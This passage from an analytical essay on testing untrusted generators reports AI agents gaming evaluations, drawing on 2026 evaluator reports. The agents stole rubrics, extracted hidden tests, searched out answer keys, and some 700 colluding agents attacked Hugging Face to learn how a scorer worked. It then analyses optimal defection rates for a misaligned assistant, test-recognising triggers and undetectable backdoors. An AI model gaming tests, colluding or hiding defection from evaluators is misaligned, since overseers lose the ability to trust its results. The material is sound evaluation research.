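Counting bits does not help if the generator can read the trials. In 2026, several evaluators reported agents that tried to obtain hidden tests, answer keys or details of the scoring. According to Rogero's summary of METR's May Frontier Risk Report, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of an evaluation called MirrorCode. Its methods included trying to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

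Anthropic had described related behaviour in March, when it examined the same model's results on BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent can find obscure facts on the web. In some runs, the model identified the benchmark and searched for the answers. Rogero reports two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover answer keys. The effect on the overall score seems to have been small. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its testing, Anthropic states that an improved check found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

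Cheating affected the result much more when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of tasks that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, although it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence such rates.

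The largest case is the attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible to pass honestly because of mistakes in the benchmark.

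A hidden test offers no protection if its answer is already public. Rogero cites a review in which the software company Cursor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects. An auditor model judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

Agents often turn to another source when one is blocked. When the Qwen Team blocked certain ways of reaching the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands. The team later added a monitor that examined the whole record of each training run and penalised suspicious ways of getting information. The team reports that, averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures count only the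 shortcuts that the monitor recognised, and the team had to keep adding new ones to the monitor's list as they emerged during training.

### What closes each route

Separate custody is the remedy for extraction. The utility would keep the trials, the scoring program and the detailed results on machines the generator can't reach, or leave them with a different organisation. Whoever holds them runs the controller and sends back only the agreed verdict. Separate custody matters most for software, because a submitted program runs in the same place as the tests and could report what it finds there. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions show that a generator can also learn about the tests through the channel it uses to hand in work. Separate custody doesn't prevent inference, because a generator can still guess the contents of a file it never sees.

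Engineers can restrict what the generator learns from feedback by limiting the number of scored submissions. If they allow five pass/fail answers on 1,000 trials, ε is 0.06. They have to set the limit before the first submission and count everything that earlier versions of the controller revealed toward it. The limit also has to cover the generator's training, because training a model on scores from these trials may reveal far more bits of information than there are trials.

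New trials only partly protect against inference. A generator can't remember a trial that didn't exist when it was trained, and new trials also reset k to zero. But if the same engineers write the new trials with the same habits, the generator can still predict what those trials will leave out. The utility could ask people who have never seen the old trials to write the new ones, or draw the trials at random after the controller is final. If the engineers suspect that someone has leaked the trials, they have to close the leak and then replace the trials.

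## What secrecy costs honest makers and testers

Separate custody and a strict limit on pass/fail answers make it hard for a generator to learn the trials, but also for anyone outside the utility to notice that a trial is wrong. If one of the 800 held-back start-ups requires the pump to reach full speed faster than the pipe can withstand, a sound controller will fail that trial, and its supplier will learn only that the controller failed.

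### Mistakes in tests that outsiders cannot see

Such mistakes are common even in suites that many people use. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to open-source programs. A model gets a description of the fault and the existing code, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

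In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. For instance, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the repair of two others.

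The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model often failed, and a test that accepts bad code would rarely show up among those. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming its models' failures on faulty tests. But it created this set itself in 2024 to remove such faults, and many got through even though three experts reviewed every problem.

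Faulty hidden tests also favour models that have already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the program's release notes. A maker working only from the description will probably fail a task like this, and a pass suggests outside knowledge.

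OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the sound ones. Some of these passes may come from overly lenient tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Others may come from memory or good guesses.

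Both audits were possible because the tasks and tests were public. Epoch AI, an outside organisation, could also review the older set, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the set "Flawed". There is no reason to expect fewer mistakes in a suite that outsiders can't examine, and its users can't estimate how many there are. Publication also had a drawback, since every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

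The usual reply is that a test can be hidden from the generator but shown to some other people. The utility could let independent engineers examine the trials in confidence, and publish each trial once it has stopped using it. This seems a good precaution, although every extra reader could leak the trials, and expert reviewers can miss a lot, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A supplier whose controller failed could also ask the independent engineers to check the trial, without learning what it was.

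### When announcing the test works better

Even a faultless secret test affects how makers divide their effort. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares a school test to police patrols on a road. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $5 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $100 for each watched mile and drivers don't know where the police are, speeding costs an average of $10 a mile, so the driver keeps to the limit all the way. If the fine is only $30, speeding costs an average of $3 a mile, so the driver speeds all the way. In that case the police should announce where they are, because a driver who is sure of a $30 fine will at least slow down on the 10 watched miles.

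More generally, let V be the gain from speeding on a mile, K the fine and g the share of the road that the police watch. Hiding the patrols works better when gK > V, because drivers then obey everywhere. Announcing them works better when gK < V < K. When V > K, drivers speed whatever the police do.

For a student, V is the effort of learning one more topic. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, because otherwise they may learn very little. Students who learn easily do better when they don't know what the test will cover, since they will then study the whole subject.

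Lazear's model favours hidden trials of the pump controller if the utility can test a large share of the situations and the generator loses a lot by being rejected. If the utility can run only a few trials and the generator loses little by failing, the utility may gain more by announcing the situations that matter most. The results of *Building to the Test* fit this: agents with access to the tests covered more of the tested behaviours but often neglected the untested library. But Lazear's model assumes that drivers know the fine and consider it together with the odds of being caught, and a language model may not decide how much effort to make in that way.

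### Secret models in bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the estimate to decide how much capital the bank must hold. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) asks whether the regulator should show banks the model behind the estimate.

In their theory, a bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank passes if it buys the safe asset, or if it buys the risky one and the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. The bank always wants to buy the risky asset, but that is good for society only when the asset's value in a crisis is high enough.

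If the regulator reveals an estimate above the pass mark, the bank buys the asset even when it knows that the estimate is too optimistic. If the estimate stays secret, the bank has to consider its chance p of passing. It gains u if it passes and loses c if it fails, so it buys only when

pu ≥ (1 − p)c, or p ≥ c/(u + c).

The regulator's estimate is usually higher for better assets, so the bank is more likely to pass with an asset it knows is good. Secrecy therefore leads the bank to act on what it knows. But when failure is costly, secrecy also leads the bank to turn down good assets. If c equals u, the bank needs a 50% chance of passing to accept an asset, and if c is four times u, it needs 80%.

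Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is better than full disclosure. Secrecy discourages gaming, and the regulator can lower the pass mark to keep the bank from being too cautious. When the pass mark is fixed and secrecy makes the bank too cautious, the regulator does best to reveal some of the estimates that would fail and stay silent about the rest. Full disclosure can also be better than secrecy if one pass mark must apply to very different banks.

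A maker of pump controllers may similarly know an unusual way to start a pump that causes smaller surges, but avoid it because the hidden trials might assume the usual way. The utility would then never see the better design, and the loss would not show up in any pass rate. Lowering the pass mark is a poor remedy when a faulty controller can burst a pipe. The utility could instead make failing the trials less serious by allowing resubmissions, but each answer would reveal something about the trials. Or it could publish a list of things that will certainly lead to rejection, which is close to what Leitner and Williams recommend for a fixed pass mark.

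### The Federal Reserve's move to disclosure

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used to give banks only a broad description of its stress-test models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas that the test captured poorly. Since 2019 the Fed has published more about certain equations and variables, and in 2025 it proposed to disclose much more. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test, so that it could first use public comments to correct any deficiencies in the models. As with the SWE-bench audits, the argument for openness is that outsiders can help find flaws in a test if they can see how it works.

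The Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6 to 1, according to Campbell's (2026) *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a report by the Brazilian outlet TNOnline, describes two final rules that largely follow the 2025 proposals. Under the first, which also sets the models for the 2027 test, the Fed will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. Under the second, the Fed will average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. It expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, with little change in the total.

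Governor Michael Barr opposed the final rules, arguing that they significantly weaken the test and make it less credible. In a letter quoted in Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*, lawmakers who objected to the proposal cited the Fed's own former view that disclosure could let banks change their results "without materially changing their risk profile."

These worries have a precedent in US mortgage regulation. Regulators began stress tests of the government-sponsored mortgage companies in 2002 and had to disclose the model in full. The tests never revealed the companies' huge shortfall of capital, according to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*. The economists it quotes suggest that the duty to disclose may have been one reason the model stayed static. If so, disclosure did harm by slowing changes to the test, which is a different problem from gaming.

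Guynn, in a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, defends disclosure by pointing out that much so-called gaming looks like compliance. A driver who goes 74.9 where the limit is 75 is obeying the law. This is a fair point where the published rule captures what the regulator wants, but the stress test estimates losses in only a few hypothetical recessions, and a bank can do well in those and remain exposed to others. The first test under the new rules will be in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how banks will respond.

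### Honest makers who guess wrong

Leitner and Williams show that secrecy can discourage good choices. Secrecy can also cause a tester to reject people who made good choices and would have passed an open test. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules, such as those for granting loans, when applicants can change how they appear to the rule. Ghalme and colleagues use "price of opacity" to mean the extra mistakes a tester makes by hiding the rule, as a share of all decisions. They give conditions under which this price is above zero, so the tester would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

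Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true credit score is at least 600, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 20 points. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 620, everyone who deserves a loan can reach it and nobody else can. Now suppose the lender keeps the same cutoff but hides it, and applicants believe it is 610. Those with true scores from 600 to 609 inflate them only to 610, and those from 610 to 619 don't inflate theirs at all. The lender rejects both groups, although they all deserve loans. Hiding the cutoff doesn't screen out any more undeserving applicants, because the published cutoff already excluded them all.

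The harm arises because the lender chose a cutoff for applicants who know the rule and then hid the rule. The lender could lower the cutoff, as Leitner and Williams suggest for banks, but it would need to know what the applicants believe. The repair that failed because the agent didn't know the name `get_annotation` is a similar case. An agent that knew the name could have used it with no extra effort, and without making its code any better or worse.

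### Publishing the range and hiding the draw

These costs arise mostly because makers do not know what the tester wants. With a randomized test, the utility can publish the requirement, how it measures success and the full range of possible trials, and keep secret only which trials it draws.

This would have prevented most of the faults in the SWE-bench Verified audit. About nine in ten of the faulty tasks had tests that required something missing from the description, and a complete description would have included it. Outsiders could check the published range for impossible requirements before anyone failed because of them. A maker with an unusual but sound design could see that the design would pass any trial in the range, so the maker would have no reason to be overcautious. In the stress-test model, this maker's p is close to 1, while p is lower for a maker that neglects part of the range.

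Publishing the range also shows the generator what lies outside it, such as cold starts. But such gaps are often easy to guess, and publication lets honest suppliers and outside engineers point them out. Publication harms the utility more when the generator would not have guessed the gap and no outsider notices it.

Some requirements are also hard to turn into a range of trials. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks for some purposes. In its GDPVal benchmark, trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. A tester can publish the reviewers' criteria, but makers still have to guess how the reviewers will apply them.

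## Randomized tests drawn after the artifact is fixed

Held-back tests work only while they stay hidden from the generator, so the utility has to keep its 800 start-ups secret for as long as it uses them. Trials drawn at random after handover need much less protection. The engineers can announce the range and the method of drawing in advance, publish the trials once they are over, and draw new ones for the next controller.

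### Drawing after the deadline

SMT-COMP, an annual competition for SMT solvers, draws its tests at random after the entries are fixed. SMT solvers are programs that determine whether any values would make a logical formula true. The test formulas come from a public library, so entrants can practise on all of them. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) describes how a program selects the formulas using a seed, a number that determines all its random choices. To get the seed, the organizers add together the whole numbers that entrants submit with their solvers, then add 100 times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange share index.

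In 2025, SMT-COMP accepted final versions until Friday 27 June and took the stock index value for its random seed from the following Monday, so nobody could know the seed while they could still change a solver. If the exchange had opened a few hours before the deadline, the last entrant could have worked out which formulas would be selected, and could even have chosen the number it contributed to the seed to get a convenient set.

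The share index also protects entrants from the organizers, who can't choose a seed that favours or harms a particular solver. Since the selection program is public, an entrant can rerun it and check the draw. In the same way, a supplier whose pump controller failed a random trial could confirm that the engineers had not chosen that trial to make the controller fail, whereas with a secret suite the supplier would have to trust them.

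Drawing the test late doesn't help against a solver that stores the answer to every formula in the library. The organizers therefore scramble the formulas slightly so that a solver can't recognise them by how they are written, and the rules treat relying on such recognition as cheating. The library is much narrower than the requirement, which includes formulas that nobody has collected yet, so a solver could store every answer in the library and still fail on other formulas. A controller that stores a correct response to every situation in the utility's published range is a good controller if that range contains every situation that can occur in service.

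### Checking a matrix product

For some problems, a single random check has a good chance of exposing any error. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for matrix multiplication in the late 1970s. It is one of the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm, according to the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis*.

Suppose a generator multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and hands over the result C. Repeating the work by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. The tester can instead pick a random column r of n zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes only three products of a matrix and a column (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*), or about 3 million multiplications when n is 1,000.

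If C is correct, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a row d with a non-zero entry dᵢ. Each possible column r has a partner r′ that differs from it only in position i. The products d·r and d·r′ differ by dᵢ, so they can't both be zero. At least one column in each pair therefore exposes the error, so a column chosen at random exposes it with probability at least one half. UC Riverside's *FreivaldsTrick* uses this pairing to prove the bound for arithmetic modulo 2, and the argument also works for ordinary numbers. A wrong answer passes k independent checks with probability at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million for 20 checks.

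The generator can be told all of this. Suppose the correct answer contains the row (5, 6) and the generator returns (6, 5). Of the four possible columns of zeros and ones, (1, 0) and (0, 1) expose the swap, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss it. If the tester always used (1, 1), which compares row totals, the generator could swap numbers within any row without being caught. Telling the generator that the column will be random doesn't help it, because at least half of all columns expose any wrong answer. According to Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), it is a longstanding challenge to remove even part of this randomness and still check the product faster than by multiplying.

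### Programs that fail on rare inputs

Freivalds' check works because a single wrong number in C makes at least half of all possible checks fail. Mistakes in a program don't generally spread like this, although some mathematical functions have a structure that testers can use in a similar way. For example, a pump controller can handle every start-up correctly except those with the tank between 62% and 63% full, and only a trial in that range will reveal the fault.

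Let ε be the share of start-ups in service on which the controller fails. If the engineers draw m start-ups independently, with the same frequencies as in service, the controller passes them all with probability

(1 − ε)^m

To catch it with 95% probability, they need this to be at most 0.05. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

m ≈ ln 20 / ε ≈ 3/ε

Start-up tests need about 300 trials for a fault that affects one start-up in 100, and about 30,000 for one that affects one in 10,000. Each of Freivalds' checks at least halves an error's chance of going undetected, but it takes 693 start-up trials to halve that chance for a fault that affects one start-up in 1,000.

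The formula depends on neither the size of the range nor the generator's knowledge, so a thousand random trials are as informative about 10^30 possible situations as about a million. But the trials have to be statistically representative of service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress this for predictions of software reliability in general in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If one start-up in 1,000 is a cold start, 1,000 random trials have a 37% chance of including no cold starts. A controller that always fails when cold could then pass, and it would fail about 10 times in 10,000 start-ups.

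The engineers could draw another 300 trials from cold starts alone, which would probably catch any fault that affects at least 1% of such starts. Their estimate for service as a whole would then have to allow for the extra cold starts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a statistical method that can make this kind of correction when testers know how their trials differ from use.

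The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* is mainly intended for deciding when to stop testing. Engineers who test until they like the result can easily mislead themselves. If they wait for 3,000 successful start-ups in a row, even a controller that fails once in 1,000 start-ups will eventually pass, after about 19,000 trials on average. With this method, testers keep updating an upper limit on the probability of a failure they have not seen before, and stop when it falls below a threshold they set in advance. The calculation controls the risk of stopping too early, even though the results determine when they stop.

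### The generator's best reply

A hostile generator can use the same formula to decide how often its controller should fail. Assume that the controller can't distinguish trials from service, so ε is the same in both. The generator wants as many failures as possible over N start-ups in service, and a controller that the utility rejects causes none. The expected number of failures is

F(ε) = (1 − ε)^m × εN

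Differentiating gives

F′(ε) = N(1 − ε)^(m−1) × [1 − (m + 1)ε]

This is positive when ε is below 1/(m + 1) and negative above it, so the generator does best with ε = 1/(m + 1). The results below are for 1,000 trials and 10,000 start-ups in service.

| Share of start-ups that fail | Chance of acceptance | Failures in service if accepted | Expected failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
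| 1/1,001 (about 0.1%) | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The generator can't raise the expected number above 3.7, even with exact details of how the engineers will draw the trials. In general, the maximum is about N/(2.7m), so running ten times as many trials reduces it to a tenth. To get close to the maximum, the generator also has to estimate how often each situation occurs in service, for example to find a range of tank levels that comes up about once in 1,000 start-ups.

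If a single burst main could flood a district, the number of failures is the wrong thing to limit. A generator that needs only one failure will maximise the probability that its controller passes the trials and then fails at least once:

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

The maximum occurs when (1 − ε)^N = m/(m + N), which here is 1/11. The generator's best ε is then about 0.024%, or one failure in about 4,200 start-ups. The controller has a 79% chance of passing the trials and, if it passes, a 91% chance of failing at least once in service. It therefore passes and then fails in service about 72% of the time. If the utility ran 10,000 trials, one for every start-up in service, the generator could still achieve this 25% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% takes about 70,000 trials.

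Random testing thus gives a useful bound on the expected number of failures, but 1,000 trials offer little protection against a single catastrophic one. The generator can also place that failure where it will do the most damage, because ε measures only how often failures happen.

### The evaluation game

The figures of 37% and 10 failures also appear in a model that Kovařík and colleagues call an evaluation game. In it, an AI coding assistant can comply with each request or defect by writing vulnerable code, and the company releases the assistant only if it never defects in 1,000 tests. The tests almost certainly catch an assistant that defects at a fixed rate of 1%, but they never catch one that can tell when it is being tested. An assistant between these cases chooses its own defection rate, but it has to use the same rate in tests and in real use because it can't tell them apart and doesn't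 remember earlier tests.

The assistant gets nothing if the company rejects it. After release, it gets 1 each time it defects and u each time it complies. With m tests, its best defection rate is

p = 1 − [1/(1 − u)] × [m/(m + 1)]

When u = 0, this gives 1/(m + 1), the same answer as for the pump controller. Kovařík and colleagues start from even odds that the assistant is misaligned. An aligned assistant always passes and a misaligned one passes 37% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. With the fixed rate of 1%, that probability fell below 1 in 20,000.

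The result depends heavily on u. If u is above 1/1,001, the formula gives a negative rate, so the assistant does best never to defect. For example, if each honest use is worth 0.002 to the assistant, 10,000 honest uses are worth 20. Defecting once in 1,000 uses would raise its total after release to 30, but the company would release it only 37% of the time, so it would get 11 on average. If u is −1, the assistant would rather face rejection than do honest work. Its best defection rate is then about 50%, and the tests are practically certain to catch it.

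Tests that look like real use can therefore either catch a hostile system or give it a reason to behave well. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows in a related model that a tester that commits in advance to a way of testing can achieve either goal arbitrarily well by adding tests. A tester that can't commit can still catch a misaligned system, but only if the system doesn't remember earlier tests and so can't be sure whether its current task is real. SMT-COMP enforces a simple version of this forgetting by deleting any files a solver writes during a run, so the solver can't use them in later runs. Its rules also forbid solvers to contact other machines.

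The pump calculation assumed that the generator gains nothing from a controller that works. A generator that also wanted the utility to accept its later controllers would have more to lose from a failed trial, and might do better to build one that works. The utility can't rely on the generator having this goal, because it doesn't know what the generator wants.

Kovařík and colleagues also warn against concluding from their model that a large enough set of tests can make the harm from misaligned AI as small as we like. The conclusion doesn't hold if the system can do harm that the tests don't detect, or if it can sometimes detect with certainty that it is in use rather than being tested. A pump controller that counts its starts may be able to do this once the count passes the number of trials the utility has announced.

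### Failure rates too low to measure

Some requirements are far stricter than one failure in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that airliners have fewer than 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They don't consider this excessive for a critical system, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

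In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar level of reliability by testing. If a system has a probability of 10^(−9) of failing on a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. On average, a single copy on test would run for more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

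Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait nearly enough. Faults that often cause errors tend to show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of one experimental program and extrapolated it. If the trend held, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

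Even modest requirements are harder to demonstrate than a clean record might suggest. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no information about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program thus has only an even chance of lasting as long again. The same reasoning applies to start-ups instead of hours. A controller that has started 1,000 times without a failure has a 1,000/11,000 chance, or 9%, of getting through the next 10,000 starts without one. This calculation does not assume a hostile generator. Engineers usually have some reason to expect better, but then most of their confidence comes from that expectation, not from the tests. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim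 a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe the claim before testing starts.

Such a belief could come from a simple design that people understand, or from a series of small changes to a product they already trust. An artifact that nobody can read provides little basis of either kind. A safety margin doesn't help much with software. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load, but a controller that works with an empty tank and a full one may still fail when the tank is 62% full.

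The generator's record is weak evidence too. If its first 20 controllers all met the requirement and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method gives a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next one will. This assumes that every controller has the same independent chance of success, which would be false if the generator sabotaged only important orders.

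Pump controllers do have one advantage over aircraft software, because pumps start rarely and a computer may be able to simulate a start quickly. Butler and Finelli recognise this exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test of that input takes a tenth of a second, testing to the 10^(−9) level takes 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They doubt this helps with many real systems, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input. The testers also need time to check each answer.

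If a simulated pump start took a tenth of a second, the utility could run 3 million of them in about three and a half days. A generator designed to cause one failure in 10,000 start-ups would then have at most about a 0.1% chance of success, compared with 72% for 1,000 trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and how the results are judged. If the simulator underestimates surges in old pipes, all 3 million start-ups will contain the same error. The 0.1% figure also holds only if the controller cannot tell the simulator from a real pump.

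## Artifacts that recognise a trial

A test rig can satisfy the engineers and still give the controller different readings from a real pumping station. When a pump starts, a pressure wave travels along the pipe at roughly a kilometre a second, and part of it returns from the far end. The echo comes back within a twentieth of a second on a rig with 20 metres of pipe, but takes about ten seconds on a 5-kilometre main. A generator could write a controller that brings the pump up to speed safely if the echo is quick and causes a surge if it is slow.

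The calculations for random tests assumed that a fault appears as often in trials as in service, but a fault that depends on the echo may not. Let ε be the probability that the trigger is present in a trial, and δ the probability that it is present at a start-up in service. A controller that fails whenever the trigger is present passes m independent trials with probability (1 − ε)^m and then fails at about δN of its N start-ups in service. With 1,000 trials and 10,000 start-ups, the expected number of failures in service is at most 3.7 if ε and δ are equal. If ε is 0.0001 and δ is 0.5, the controller passes the trials about 90% of the time and then fails about 5,000 times.

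Such a gap between trial and use can arise without anyone planning it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on very few snowy roads. Its owner may drive through snow on nearly every trip.

### How wrong a tester can be

Srivastava calls a difference between the two rates "trigger separation" and calculates how much it can mislead a tester who sees only an artifact's behaviour. The paper is about AI models, but its proofs treat a model as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, so they also cover a simple controller with no memory of earlier starts.

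The first result concerns a passive tester, who draws m trials at random from a fixed range. Imagine two controllers that behave identically unless the trigger is present. One is sound, and the other fails whenever the trigger is present. A single trial can tell them apart only if it contains the trigger, which has probability ε. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no trial contains it and the engineers get the same results from both controllers. Their estimate of the failure rate in service is then the same for both, although the true rates differ by δL, where L is the extra loss when the trigger is present. One estimate can't be close to both rates. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two controllers, the average error is at least

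(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If L is 1, the loss is the share of start-ups that fail. With m = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. However the engineers turn their results into an estimate, it can be off by 11 percentage points on average. The bound could be twice as high, because when the results are the same, the errors for the two controllers add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. That gives 0.23 in this example.

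More trials lower Srivastava's bound only if ε is above zero. With 30,000 trials, the bound falls to 0.006. If the trigger never occurs in trials, ε is zero and the bound stays at 0.125 however many trials the engineers run.

An adaptive tester can choose each trial in the light of earlier results and try inputs outside the usual range. To make this freedom useless, Srivastava scatters the trigger over all possible inputs as if by lottery, so that any input the tester picks has probability ε of containing it. The chance of finding it in m trials is then at most mε, and the lower bound on the error is

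(εL/4)(1 − mε)

In the same example this is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than for the passive tester. The bound contains ε where the earlier one had δ, because a trigger scattered at random is as rare in service as in trials. Srivastava stresses that a large gap between the two rates needs privileged information in deployment, meaning something present in use that is absent from the trials and that the tester can't supply. Snow no longer meets this condition once somebody thinks of testing the car in it.

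### Triggers that need a secret

The paper's third result uses a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose every command to an artifact includes two 128-bit numbers, x and π. The artifact applies the function to π and misbehaves if the result equals x. If the tester picks both numbers at random, this happens with probability 2^(−128). In service, somebody with the key works out a matching π for every x, so the artifact misbehaves every time. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power can tell this artifact from a safe one.

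The result also requires that the tester can't compute the function forwards. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, calculate the matching x and set off the trigger on the first attempt. Srivastava therefore assumes the function is hidden inside the artifact.

Under that assumption, the one-way function doesn't seem essential. A random 128-bit password stored in the artifact would be just as hard to guess. With either trigger, somebody has to send the right signal in service. This is a serious possibility for software that takes messages from outside, but much less likely for a pump controller that receives commands only from the utility's own control room. Engineers could also record real commands and replay them in trials, which would set off either trigger. Srivastava's tester has no access to data from service, so it can't do this.

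Srivastava compares the construction with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), in which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a backdoor that someone plants in a model during training. Their result, which also rests on cryptographic assumptions, implies that no practical amount of testing would reveal the backdoor in some models, so testers can't expect any method to find every backdoor.

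Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint and warrants some caution. One of its proofs, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains abandoned calculations. The passive bound is easier to trust because it follows from a standard argument that readers can check by hand. All the bounds describe worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models contain triggers.

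### What an artifact can sense

A generator can use a difference between trials and service only if the artifact responds to it. A drug molecule responds to temperature, acidity and the other chemicals around it. If a trial excludes patients who take a certain medicine, a harmful reaction with that medicine has an ε of zero and a larger δ once doctors prescribe the drug widely. Testers can remove this difference by admitting such patients, and the molecule can respond to few other conditions.

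A printed plan can't detect a drill, but the people who carry it out can see what is happening around them, so its steps can depend on conditions that may never occur in a drill. A flood plan, for example, might include a step that applies only when the telephone network is down. Reviewers can at least find every such condition by reading the plan, even if they can't foresee what each step would lead to.

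A machine with electronic controls has much more information it can use to recognise a trial. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) lists the readings that a car's engine computer uses, including the temperature of the fuel, oil and coolant, air pressure, vehicle speed, exhaust oxygen, the positions of the pedals and the selected gear. The computer can also exchange messages with the car's other control units.

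Networked software may have access to the date, its machine's name, customer records, traffic volume and replies from outside websites. Testers have to reproduce every one of these that the generator might have used, because a single mistake can reveal the trial.

### The Volkswagen defeat device

Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main US city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the details are published, independent laboratories can repeat the test, but carmakers also knew exactly what a car would need to recognise.

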